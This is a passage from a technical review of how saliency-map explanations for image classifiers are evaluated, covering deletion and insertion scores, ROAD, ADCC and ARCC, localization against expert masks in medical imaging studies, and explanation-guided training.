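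Picard and colleagues prove that, for any linear model, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible deletion score if the evaluator replaces pixels with zero. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best if the evaluator adds random noise instead, but this second proof contains a mistake. Their noise is positive on average, so it tends to raise the output wherever the weight is positive, and the best order would be the reverse of the gradient's. The conclusion would hold for noise that darkens pixels on average. With either kind of noise, the best order depends only on the weights and not on the pixels' contributions to the output, so the methods that score best still depend on how the evaluator changes the pixels.

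On the ResNet-50, insertion rankings changed much less with the replacement value. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. At each step, they used the network's internal features to measure the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. This is partly because a good insertion curve rises early, while most of the image is still blank, whereas a good deletion curve is high only near the start, while the image is almost intact. Insertion may therefore reward whichever map brings the image close to the training data most quickly. This supports the preference for deletion in *Making Sense of Dependence*, but only if the replacement value removes information.

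In tests by Picard and colleagues, replacement values that erased more information also moved the image further from the training data, and none erased it well without producing unfamiliar images. The network also confidently predicted a class for most images made up entirely of replacement values. Blücher and colleagues had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this did not stabilize the rankings either. ROAD uses a similar difference, so its rankings may also depend on how it fills in the pixels.

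Using a generative model to fill removed regions with realistic content can give misleading scores when the network relies on a shortcut. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map highlights the snow, the evaluator removes it, and the generative model paints in more snow. The output hardly changes, so the correct map gets a bad score. If a map wrongly highlights the dog, the generative model paints in more snow there too. In a brain scan, such a model would replace a removed tumour with healthy-looking tissue but might redraw the surrounding anatomy unchanged when that is removed, which would favour maps that match the expert mask.

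One proposal is to compute a separate replacement image for each network that drives the features entering its last layer to zero. This gave a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training data. However, what counts as "empty" then depends on the network's internal state, so two networks get different replacement images, which makes comparing them harder.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI volumes, and again their ranking could change depending on how the evaluator altered the image.

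Medical classifiers often have only two or three classes, which makes it harder to test an explanation by erasing parts of the image. A network with 1,000 classes can give them all low probabilities when the evidence is gone, but a two-class network must give one class at least 0.5, even for a blank image. If it classifies blank images as healthy, erasing anything will seem to remove evidence of disease. In *Few-class Fidelity*, Marchadour, Soto Vega and colleagues (2026) designed a faithfulness score for this situation, using generated changes that stay within the training distribution and make the network uncertain. They compared it with localization and segmentation scores on medical and everyday images, including CT scans used to detect contrast agent and photographs of vehicles. They conclude that the subject area, the preparation of the data and the choice of explanation method are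 closely linked when someone checks a new network. A ranking of explanation methods on everyday photographs is therefore a poor guide to the best method for a two-class CT classifier.

### Trivial maps that score well

Another way to test a metric is to give it a map that explains nothing. Average Drop is a common faithfulness score for class-activation methods. It multiplies the image by the map, so that only the highlighted parts stay visible, and measures the relative fall in the class probability. A lower score is better. A map that highlights the whole image leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* discusses a trivial map of this kind, called Fake-CAM.

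*Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) tried to prevent this by combining Average Drop with two other scores. Complexity is the average value of the map, on a scale of 0 to 1, so a map that highlights everything has the worst possible complexity. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, which the same method computes after the image has been multiplied by the first. The combined score, ADCC, is their harmonic mean:

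ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so ADCC gives the all-ones map a score near zero. Domeniconi and colleagues found a trivial map that still scores well. It gives every pixel a value of 0.5, apart from one pixel with 0 and one with 1. Multiplying an image by this map only dims it, and a network can usually still recognise a dim photograph. If the output doesn't change, Average Drop is 0. Complexity is 0.5, and coherency is 1 because the map doesn't depend on the image and so is the same for the dimmed version. ADCC is then 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. A genuine map with a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.3 and an Average Drop of 0.2 would get 0.79.

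In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, a half-strength map did about as well as real class-activation maps on both Average Drop and ADCC. ROAD gave low scores to this map and to two other trivial maps, one random and one with a value of 1 almost everywhere. A map with nearly equal values everywhere doesn't rank pixels meaningfully, so removing its "most important" pixels does about as much damage as removing its "least important" ones.

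They therefore replaced Average Drop with ROAD:

ARCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD)

If the half-strength map has a ROAD score of 0.02, its ARCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 50), or about 0.06. In the five-region example, with each map scaled from 0 to 1 and perfect coherency assumed for both, the ARCC is 0.85 for map A and 0.32 for map B.

ROAD depends only on the order of the values in a map, while ARCC also depends on the values themselves. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.01 into 0.56 and brightens the whole map. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

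Insertion and deletion can also miss highlighting that spreads too far. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two masks for the same image of handwritten digits. Both keep enough of the image for a correct prediction, but one is tight and the other includes features that the network clearly does not use. Their insertion scores are 0.981 and 0.986, and their deletion scores are both 0.118. The paper's own score, which subtracts a penalty for size, is 0.617 for the tight mask and −0.019 for the wide one. An expert annotation of the relevant digit would also favour the tight mask, so localization would correctly separate two explanations that have nearly equal insertion and deletion scores.

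Domeniconi and colleagues tested which metric best tracks the ground truth by generating images with known evidence. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with random colours, sizes, angles and positions. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not predict the class, and the test images used backgrounds that were absent from training. The networks reached about 99 percent accuracy. The team then ran ten explanation methods on four networks, measured how closely each map matched the pixels of the shape, and correlated this match with each metric. They repeated the test on the FunnyBirds images, using that benchmark's own overall score as the ground truth.

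ARCC had the highest correlation on the shapes and was about equal to ROAD on FunnyBirds. Average Drop had the lowest correlation in both tests, which casts doubt on the many papers that rely on it.

ARCC's lead over ROAD on the shapes is less convincing. Many of the shapes are very small, so a compact map is usually closer to the truth, and ARCC rewards compactness directly. The lead disappears on FunnyBirds. The test also assumes that the networks use every pixel of a shape, although one corner might be enough to tell a square from a circle. The test therefore partly measures agreement with an outline, as a localization score does.

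The preference for compact maps would be a problem for diffuse disease. If a network correctly relies on scarring that covers 80 percent of the image, an exact map has a complexity of about 0.8. Even with perfect coherency and ROAD scores, its ARCC cannot exceed 3 / (1 + 5 + 1) = 0.43.

The same bias toward smaller maps affects Domeniconi and colleagues' evaluation of their own method, RefineCAM. RefineCAM multiplies the maps from several layers, which tends to shrink the highlighted area and so lower the complexity. On a ResNet18, it raised the ARCC of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 and that of Score-CAM from 0.37 to 0.54, but lowered that of Guided Grad-CAM from 0.51 to 0.44. The standard deviations across images were around 0.3. Some of the gains may come from smaller maps rather than more faithful ones.

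### Bounding boxes, outlines and the centre of the image

A localization score from the Pointing Game means little unless the study also gives the score for a random or central point on the same images. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods on eight networks, one of them a ResNet-50 and the rest transformers or hybrids. A randomly chosen pixel fell inside the object's bounding box in about 61 percent of their images, close to what the average size of the boxes predicts. The earlier result on PASCAL VOC 2007 suggests that always choosing the centre can do even better.

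On the ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92, so the score barely distinguishes those eight. Nishankar and colleagues also calculated relevance mass accuracy within the object's exact outline, but only for the gradient and class-activation methods. The table shows both localization scores and two faithfulness scores for the ResNet-50. Faithfulness estimate compares a map's values with the changes in the network's output as the evaluator covers successive groups of 448 pixels.

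| Method | Peak inside the box | Score inside the outline | Faithfulness estimate | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.229 | 0.016 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.082 | −0.024 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.178 | 0.054 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.107 | −0.005 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.86 | 0.44 | −0.001 | 0.012 |
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.138 | −0.006 |
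| Random guess | 0.61 | 0.18 | | |

(VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image. The methods scored only on boxes were occlusion at 0.95, LIME at 0.94, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP at 0.92, and RISE at 0.82.)

The outline scores are much lower. Grad-CAM puts 42 percent of its score outside the object, although its peak is nearly always inside the box. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely a product of the bounding box. The evidence comes mostly from the other networks. On three of them, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the Pointing Game but only 0.51 to 0.60 within the outline. VarGrad equalled or beat it on five of the eight networks. On the ResNet-50, the two methods tie on both measures, and Grad-CAM's lead over the plain gradient shrinks only from 0.16 to 0.14.

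The comparison also changes two things at once. The target shrinks from a box to an outline, and the score uses the whole map instead of only its peak. Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes some spillover unavoidable. Scoring the peak against the outline, or the whole map against the box, would show how much each change contributes.

### Faithfulness scores that cannot separate methods

Faithfulness correlation, in the last column of the table, was close to zero for every method and network. It ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, with a standard deviation across images of about 0.22 to 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues take this as a sign that the score is noise. The spread alone doesn't prove that, because averaging over 1,000 images reduces the standard error to about 0.007, and Grad-CAM++'s 0.054 is well above it. Stronger evidence is that the order of the methods changed from one network to the next. A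 Friedman test, which checks for a consistent order across networks, found none (p = 0.57). The same test found clear differences between methods in the Pointing Game, and the result for faithfulness estimate was borderline (p = 0.055 after correction for testing five metrics).

Localization and faithfulness can appear related or unrelated depending on the score used. Across the six methods in the table, the outline score has a rank correlation of about 0.4 with faithfulness estimate but only about 0.1 with faithfulness correlation, even though the network and explanation methods are the same. Six methods are too few to estimate either correlation reliably, but a study that reported only the second figure could wrongly conclude that the two properties are unrelated.

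The names of scores can cause similar confusion. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar and colleagues (2026) compared methods on ten medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection and on ImageNet, and the methods ranked differently on different evaluation axes. The axis called localization uses no expert annotations. It is an information curve, which tracks the network's performance as the evaluator restores more of the image's information, so it is closer to insertion than to the Pointing Game. A disagreement between this axis and a faithfulness axis is therefore between two tests of the model's behaviour, and does not show that faithful maps miss the lesion.

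Kowsar and colleagues also left out two chest X-ray datasets, ChestMNIST because of severe class imbalance and PneumoniaMNIST because the metrics varied too much. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to keep unstable numbers out of a ranking, but it means the published comparison covers only datasets on which the scores were fairly stable.

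## Comparisons on human-annotated images

On real scans and photographs, researchers don't know what a trained network relies on. They can still apply several explanation methods to the same network, score the maps for localization and faithfulness, and check whether the same methods do best on both. If the rankings match, the choice of score matters little. If they differ, possible causes include unsuitable masks, shortcuts and flawed scores.

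### A small trade-off on lymph-node tissue

Costa da Silva used PatchCamelyon, a public collection of 96-by-96-pixel images (patches) of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients. Costa da Silva trained three networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and EfficientNetB3) to identify patches containing tumour that had spread from the breast, and compared their explanation maps with expert outlines of the tumour on 2,847 test patches. The tests covered two versions of LIME. One averages the maps from three ways of dividing the image into segments, and the other adds up maps from seven square grids.

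| Method | IoU, EfficientNetB3 | IoU, average of three networks | AOPC, average of three networks | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

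Grad-CAM++ agrees best with the pathologists, and SHAP is the most faithful. Costa da Silva concludes that no method is best at everything, and recommends Grad-CAM++ for routine work and SHAP for research that needs the greatest faithfulness. The headline IoU figures are from one network, while the AOPC figures are averaged over three, but this does not affect the comparison because the methods rank in the same order by IoU on every network.

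The trade-off between agreement with expert annotations (IoU) and faithfulness to the model (AOPC) is small. The rank correlation between the two scores across the five methods is 0.7, and eight of the ten pairs of methods have the same order on both. Both exceptions involve SHAP, so a hospital choosing between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ would make the same choice using either score.

The evidence that Grad-CAM++ and SHAP differ in IoU is also inconsistent. A Wilcoxon test, which compares the two methods patch by patch, found no significant difference (p = 0.12), yet the reported 95 percent confidence intervals are far apart (0.515 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.453 to 0.467 for SHAP). Given the reported spread and number of patches, the gap of 0.06 is at least ten times its standard error, so a p-value of 0.12 is hard to explain. The intervals may be too narrow because they treat patches from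 the same slide as independent, but the Wilcoxon test makes the same assumption. The p-value is therefore weak evidence that the two methods localize equally well.

Costa da Silva attributes Grad-CAM's low scores partly to the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM++ uses the same layer and grid, so the difference between their scores must come from how they weight the feature maps. Grad-CAM's last place on AOPC is also surprising, because in a standard ResNet50 its map of the last layer matches the network's final calculation, except that Grad-CAM removes negative values. The published AOPC figures are averages over the three networks, so they do not show whether Grad-CAM also came last on the ResNet50.

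Grad-CAM++, averaged LIME and SHAP agree more with one another (Dice scores of 0.67 to 0.71) than with the pathologists' masks (0.56 to 0.61, averaged over the networks). Costa da Silva takes the agreement between such different methods as a sign that they highlight what the networks use. All three methods tend to mark large, irregular cell nuclei, which are a recognised sign of cancer, whereas a pathologist outlines an area of tissue that includes the material between the nuclei. This difference could explain the scores, but so could a shared tendency to highlight dark, high-contrast structures.

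### Labels that depend only on the centre of the patch

A PatchCamelyon patch is labelled positive if there is tumour in at least one pixel in the central 32 by 32 pixels, which make up a ninth of its area. Tumour elsewhere in the patch does not affect the label. The outlines come from annotations of whole slides and apparently are not limited to the centre.

This could penalise a faithful map heavily. Suppose a network has learned the labelling rule exactly and tumour fills the whole patch. The mask then covers 9,216 pixels, but the network relies on only 1,024 of them. A map that highlights exactly those 1,024 pixels has an IoU of 0.11, while a map that highlights the whole patch has an IoU of 1. If tumour fills half the patch, including the centre, the faithful map has an IoU of 0.22.

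The networks may not follow the rule so closely. A ResNet50 averages its feature maps over all locations, so tissue near the edge can affect the output as much as tissue in the centre. The outer tissue is also a useful clue, because tumour in the centre tends to have more tumour around it. But training patches with tumour only near the edge are labelled negative, which discourages the network from relying on outer tissue.

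Costa da Silva found that lowering the threshold to 0.3, which enlarges the highlighted area, raised the IoU of every method, for example from 0.52 to 0.56 for Grad-CAM++ and from 0.46 to 0.50 for SHAP. Raising it to 0.7 lowered every score. Enlarging a region only improves its IoU if enough of the added area lies inside the mask, so the masks often extend beyond what the maps highlight. This is some indirect evidence that the networks use only part of the tumour, but the thresholds may instead be too strict.

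Covering the outer eight-ninths of each patch and recording how much the output changes would directly test whether the networks use that region. If the output hardly changes, it would be fairer to compare the explanations with only the central part of the mask. The study does not include this test, so some methods may rank higher on IoU partly because they highlight tumour that the networks ignore.

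### Whether more accurate networks have better-placed maps

Costa da Silva also reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between a network's classification AUC and the IoU of its maps, across 15 combinations of method and network. Classification AUC measures how well a network separates the two classes and is unrelated to deletion AUC. Costa da Silva concludes that a better network may improve explanations more than a better explanation method would, and that the networks have probably learned relevant features.

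The evidence that IoU rises with AUC is thin because it comes from only three networks, with AUCs of 0.968, 0.974 and 0.987. The five methods applied to each network are not independent tests of the relationship. IoU rises with AUC for every method, but three networks would fall into this order by chance one time in six. The correlation calculated from the 15 published averages is about 0.50, well below the reported 0.81.

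Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the reverse relationship in *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*. They trained three networks to recognise drowning from post-mortem CT scans, and four radiological technologists marked signs of drowning on 150 images. Zeng and colleagues compared these annotations with maps from Score-CAM, a gradient-free class-activation method.

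| Network | Classification AUC | IoU, original maps | Share of map inside annotation | Share of annotation covered | IoU after Otsu thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

(The figures for the maps are medians, and the two "share" columns refer to the original maps.)

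The most accurate network had the lowest IoU because its maps covered the whole annotation and a large area around it. Keeping only the strongest parts of each map changed the order, giving VGG16 the highest IoU. The results therefore contradict a simple rule that accuracy improves localization, but they don't establish the opposite.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the larger networks may have overfitted the small training set. However, they did not measure faithfulness, so the network may rely on irrelevant tissue, or Score-CAM may merely spread its map too widely. The comparison is also difficult because drowning has no single definitive sign, and pathologists infer it from several nonspecific findings together.

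### Methods that lead on both measures

Localization and faithfulness agreed better in a study of prostate cancer. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster replacement for occlusion maps, which took about 27 minutes to compute for a test slide. They tested CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM and a version of LRP on a VGG-16 network, using 87 slides from 10 patients. They measured faithfulness with ROAD and localization with the Weighting Game.

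All three class-activation methods did better than occlusion and LRP on ROAD. Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM also did best on localization. CAM localized less well overall, but did about as well as they did when only the strongest parts of each map counted, because its maps generally covered more of the tissue. Krebs and colleagues report these results only as curves, and for only ten patients, so small differences between the leading methods mean little.

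CAM's maps may have been wider because the network uses global max pooling, which passes on only the strongest response in each feature map. HiResCAM's gradient is zero everywhere except at that response, while CAM applies a single weight to the whole feature map and so also highlights weaker responses that did not affect the output. In this network, HiResCAM follows the calculation more closely and also highlights a smaller area, which helps it stay inside the cancer.

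A pathologist then reviewed the CAM and HiResCAM maps without seeing the occlusion maps. Both methods found the known patterns of cancer. CAM was more sensitive to densely packed nuclei, while HiResCAM was more sensitive to single chains of nuclei and to large nuclei with pale halos, which led to many more false positives. Krebs and colleagues still chose HiResCAM, partly because it agreed well with occlusion. That reason holds only if occlusion is a good standard, but occlusion had done worse than HiResCAM on both ROAD and localization. Switching to HiResCAM cut the time for all 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours.

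Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, also report gains on both measures. Their method searches for a small set of feature maps that preserves the network's prediction. It switches off groups of feature maps, runs the rest of the network and discards a group if the predicted class stays the same. When it can't discard any more large groups, it tries smaller ones, until removing any single remaining feature map would change the prediction. If the feature maps contribute independently to the class score, testing each one once is enough. The final heatmap weights each remaining feature map by how much the class score falls without it.

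On ImageNet photographs, DD-CAM usually scored better than seven other class-activation methods, but often only slightly. On networks with a single linear layer at the end, its Average Drop was 0.139, compared with 0.153 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Its localization gains on 1,000 chest X-rays were larger.

| Method | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-CAM | 0.263 | 0.307 | 0.692 |
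| Recipro-CAM | 0.181 | 0.251 | 0.568 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.135 | 0.171 | 0.519 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.060 | 0.088 | 0.204 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.191 |

Like DD-CAM, Ablation-CAM weights feature maps by the effect of removing them, but it keeps all of them, so most of DD-CAM's advantage probably comes from discarding feature maps that the prediction does not need. Even so, less than a third of the area DD-CAM highlights lies inside the radiologists' boxes.

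Khadka and colleagues tested faithfulness on eight networks trained on photographs, and localization on a DenseNet-121 trained on chest X-rays. DD-CAM did well on both tests, but the study does not show that its X-ray maps are more faithful than those of other methods.

Preserving the prediction is also a weaker requirement than describing how the network reached it. Suppose three feature maps add 6, 3 and 1 to the score for "pneumonia", and the competing class always scores 5. The first feature map alone keeps "pneumonia" ahead, so DD-CAM discards the other two, although they supplied 40 percent of the score. The resulting saliency map can be compact and correctly placed but omit evidence the network used.

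### The same methods on two different networks

Berens scored five post-hoc methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, using three sets of medical images. Clinicians had marked small lesions on 65 photographs of the retina and on 40 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The third set was chest X-rays with boxes around areas of pneumonia. Berens measured localization by top-15 precision, and faithfulness by the deletion AUC from covering the 15 highest-scoring squares.

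The table shows the rank correlation between the two scores across the five methods, calculated from the published figures. A value of 1 means that the best-localized maps are also the most faithful.

| Network | Retinal photographs | OCT scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| VGG-16 | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The two rankings nearly match on the ResNet-50 but are unrelated on the VGG-16, although the images and methods are the same. The contrast is clearest for Grad-CAM. On the VGG-16, it had the highest precision of the five methods on retinal photographs (0.65) but the worst deletion AUC (0.79). On the ResNet-50, its precision was only 0.37, though close to the best, and its deletion AUC ranked in the middle. The networks' design may contribute, since averaging the gradients can distort Grad-CAM's last-layer map on the VGG-16 but not on the ResNet-50.

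Some of these correlations are less reliable than they look. For OCT, each method's published precision is the same on both networks to two decimal places, which is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a mistake in the table. For chest X-rays, the deletion AUCs range only from 0.97 to 0.98 on the ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.93 on the VGG-16, so rounding alone could change the order. Covering fifteen squares also hides only about 6 percent of an X-ray, and pneumonia often affects a much larger area, so this removes little of the evidence. The retinal photographs are the best evidence for a difference between the networks, but they are a single set of 65 images.

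Guided Backpropagation had the best deletion AUC for both networks on retinal photographs and OCT scans, and the highest precision in three of these four comparisons. Yet earlier tests showed that it hardly depends on the layers that decide between classes. Retinal lesions often have sharp edges, so a method that mainly redraws edges may happen to mark evidence that the network uses. If so, good scores on both measures do not prove that a method would also show when a network relied on something else.

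Berens also tested a version of Soft-CAM trained to produce sparse maps. On retinal photographs, it reached a precision of 0.52 on the ResNet-50, higher than all five post-hoc methods, but its deletion AUC of 0.78 was worse than any of theirs. On OCT scans, it had the best precision (0.86) and the best deletion AUC (0.57). However, Soft-CAM is a separately trained network, so its deletion AUCs are not directly comparable with those of the post-hoc maps.

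Berens concludes from such mismatches that networks may use signals that clinicians cannot see. That is possible, but it does not easily explain the VGG-16 results, where five maps of the same network had unrelated rankings on the two measures. If the network relied on such a signal outside the masks, the more faithful methods should tend to be less precise, and the correlation should be clearly negative instead of near zero.

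### Reversals in object detection and brain MRI

The clearest reversal comes from object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. *ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compared three explanation methods on two detectors and two photograph collections. The table gives the results for the detector Faster R-CNN on the MS-COCO collection. The faithfulness score is insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, so higher is better.

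| Method | Peak inside the box | Score inside the box | Faithfulness | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-CAME | 96.13% | 70.11% | 0.549 | 0.54 |
| D-CLOSE | 88.49% | 36.13% | 0.863 | 71.42 |
| D-RISE | 84.12% | 20.74% | 0.715 | 99.11 |

G-CAME localizes best but is the least faithful for both detectors on both collections. D-CLOSE is better than D-RISE on both properties in all four combinations of detector and collection. The trade-off between localization and faithfulness therefore appears only when G-CAME is compared with the other two methods.

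A possible explanation is that G-CAME, a class-activation method, multiplies its map by a bell-shaped mask centred on the object, which suppresses values far from it. In the earlier five-region example, map A gives 0.1 to each lesion part and 0.8 to the scanner marker, which is correct for that model. If a mask centred on the lesion leaves the lesion parts unchanged but cuts the marker's value to 0.08, relevance mass accuracy rises from 0.20 to 0.71. However, insertion minus deletion falls from 0.68 to 0.12 because the marker now ranks below the lesion parts.

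The faithfulness test may also favour D-CLOSE and D-RISE, because both methods cover parts of the image, much as insertion and deletion do. Nguyen and colleagues use this similarity to explain why methods like D-CLOSE are more faithful, but it also means the score is not a fully independent check.

A brain MRI comparison also appears to show a reversal. In *A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification*, Alelyani, Alamri and colleagues (2026) applied three explanation methods to a network that was 98.93 percent accurate on four classes. Each average apparently comes from 24 images.

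| Method | Focus Ratio | Fall in score after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.678 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.526 | 0.554 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.581 |

The two columns rank the methods in opposite orders, but Grad-CAM and SHAP differ by only 0.004 on deletion, and the table gives no measure of spread. Alelyani and colleagues interpret a high Focus Ratio as attention concentrated within the tumour. However, they introduce the score without a formula, and their description of the dataset mentions class labels but not tumour outlines. The score may only measure how concentrated a map is, regardless of where in the image the concentration falls.

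They also conclude from the Grad-CAM maps that the network relies on tumour structures rather than on irrelevant parts of the image. For pituitary tumours, the maps highlight the area around the bony hollow that holds the gland. The tumour is there, but the maps would also highlight this area if the network identified these scans by the surrounding anatomy, as networks trained on the Cheng dataset may do. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so they cannot easily show which of the two the network uses.

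### What expert masks record

An annotator usually outlines a whole object, but a classifier may need only part of it. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, examine this problem in weakly supervised segmentation, where researchers use saliency maps from a classifier to train a second model to outline objects. In their example, a map that highlights only a bird's belly may describe the classifier correctly but would be a poor outline of the bird.

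On a ResNet-50 and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, Grad-CAM had a localization accuracy of 0.94 and an IoU of 0.70. Integrated Gradients had 0.78 and 0.55, and VarGrad had 0.60 and 0.40. Somani and Prasad also report that Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60 percent of each object on the same collection, measured against outlines from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. This is hard to reconcile with an IoU of 0.70, because IoU cannot exceed the share of the object covered. The two measurements must have used different thresholds or substantially different outlines.

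Somani and Prasad then combined maps from several explanation methods and gave SAM2 the strongest and weakest points as hints about the object's location. The resulting outlines reached an average IoU of 78.4 percent, close to the 79.4 percent of a model trained on full outlines. They acknowledge that this result depended on SAM2's ability to correct and extend the maps. SAM2 can segment whole objects, so it can fill in parts of a bird that the classifier ignored. This improves the localization score without revealing anything more about the classifier.

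Medical outlines can also include healthy tissue, as when a pathologist draws one boundary around a group of cancerous glands and the normal tissue between them. Krebs and colleagues chose the Weighting Game partly because it does not penalise a map for leaving such tissue out.

Annotators also disagree about where a finding begins and ends. In the drowning study, one of the four annotators marked areas that differed significantly in size from those marked by the other three. Zeng and colleagues counted a map as consistent with an annotation if the IoU was at least 0.5. AlexNet's median IoU was 0.42 with the first annotator, 0.49 with the second, 0.50 with the third and 0.52 with the fourth, so whether the median reached the threshold depended on the annotator. The supervising radiologists approved all four sets, reasoning that annotations by different people "may not be precise but could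 be correct".

One way to allow for disagreement among experts is to measure how well a second group matches the first. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM generally localized findings better than six other methods, but its IoU with radiologists' outlines was on average 24 percent lower than that of a second group of radiologists. The gap was widest for lung lesions, and Grad-CAM generally did worse on small or irregularly shaped findings. Berens cites 2021 research by Arun and colleagues as further evidence that post-hoc maps often fail to locate disease precisely in medical images.

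Agreement between annotators is a useful guide to how closely a map can match the reference, but not the strict ceiling that Costa da Silva describes. On the same chest X-rays, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines more than the second group of radiologists did for two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). Both can have blurred borders, so two careful experts may draw quite different outlines, while a broad map may overlap well with either.

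Most masks also cover only evidence for the diagnosis. Zeng and colleagues asked their annotators to mark signs of drowning, such as fluid in the airways. In one drowning case that VGG16 misclassified, the map highlighted dry airways, which are evidence against drowning. The map may have correctly shown why the network was wrong, but no annotation of signs of drowning could have included that region. Costa da Silva avoids this problem by scoring IoU only on patches that the network classified correctly, but this excludes the mistakes that a pathologist would most want explained.

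## Training a model to produce better-placed maps

Explanation-guided training changes the network rather than the explanation method, usually so that the network's maps fall on regions that people consider relevant. This is meant to make the network rely on those regions too. If localization improves, the network may now rely on those regions, or only its maps may have changed. Faithfulness scores can help distinguish these cases, as can tests that don't use maps, such as measuring accuracy on images where a shortcut no longer predicts the label.

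### The explanation loss

Ordinary training minimizes a task loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions depart from the labels. Explanation-guided training adds a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The total loss is the task loss plus λ times the explanation loss, which grows as the map departs from a target such as an expert mask. Suppose one network has a task loss of 0.30 and an explanation loss of 0.80, and another has 0.34 and 0.40. With λ = 0.05, the totals are 0.34 and 0.36, so training favours the first network, which predicts better. Raising λ to 0.5 changes the totals to 0.70 and 0.54, and training then favours the second, which has the better maps. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the total loss, so the map must vary smoothly with the weights. Most studies therefore use gradients or Grad-CAM.

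KC and Zhang (2021), in *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*, use a simple version based on gradients:

explanation term = λ₁ × sum of squared gradients inside the box + λ₂ × sum of squared gradients outside the box

Setting λ₁ to zero gives Ross and colleagues' 2017 method, which penalizes only gradients outside the relevant region. On photographs of birds, KC and Zhang counted a success when a ResNet-50 classified the species correctly and a box around its map had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box. The success rate rose from 24 percent with ordinary training to 34 percent. Penalizing gradients equally inside and outside the annotated box, which makes no use of the annotation, gave an average of 30 percent, although the three runs varied widely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from smaller gradients overall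 rather than from learning where the bird is.

The form of the loss also affects which localization score improves. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) compared four losses on two collections of everyday photographs. Using negative relevance mass accuracy as the loss gave the best relevance mass accuracy for a given level of classification performance. A loss that favors maps that fill the whole box evenly generally gave the best IoU. Training with boxes on only 25 photographs, 1 percent of the PASCAL VOC training set, raised relevance mass accuracy by up to 23 percentage points and lowered the classification F1 score by 0.3 points. Across their experiments, they found a trade-off between localization and classification. They point out that the test photographs contain the same background clues as the training photographs,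 so a network that ignores the background loses useful information.

### How a map can move without the model

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so a penalty on gradients may leave the effect of a large change untouched. Suppose that training turns the five-region model into

f = 0.98 × (3M² − 2M³) + 0.01 × L1 + 0.01 × L2

where M runs from 0 (no scanner marker) to 1 (a complete marker). The part in brackets rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. If every training image has either a complete marker or none, the gradient for the marker is zero on all of them. The penalty outside the lesion is therefore zero, and the gradient map lies entirely on the lesion, with a relevance mass accuracy of 1. Yet removing the marker lowers the output from 1 to 0.02.

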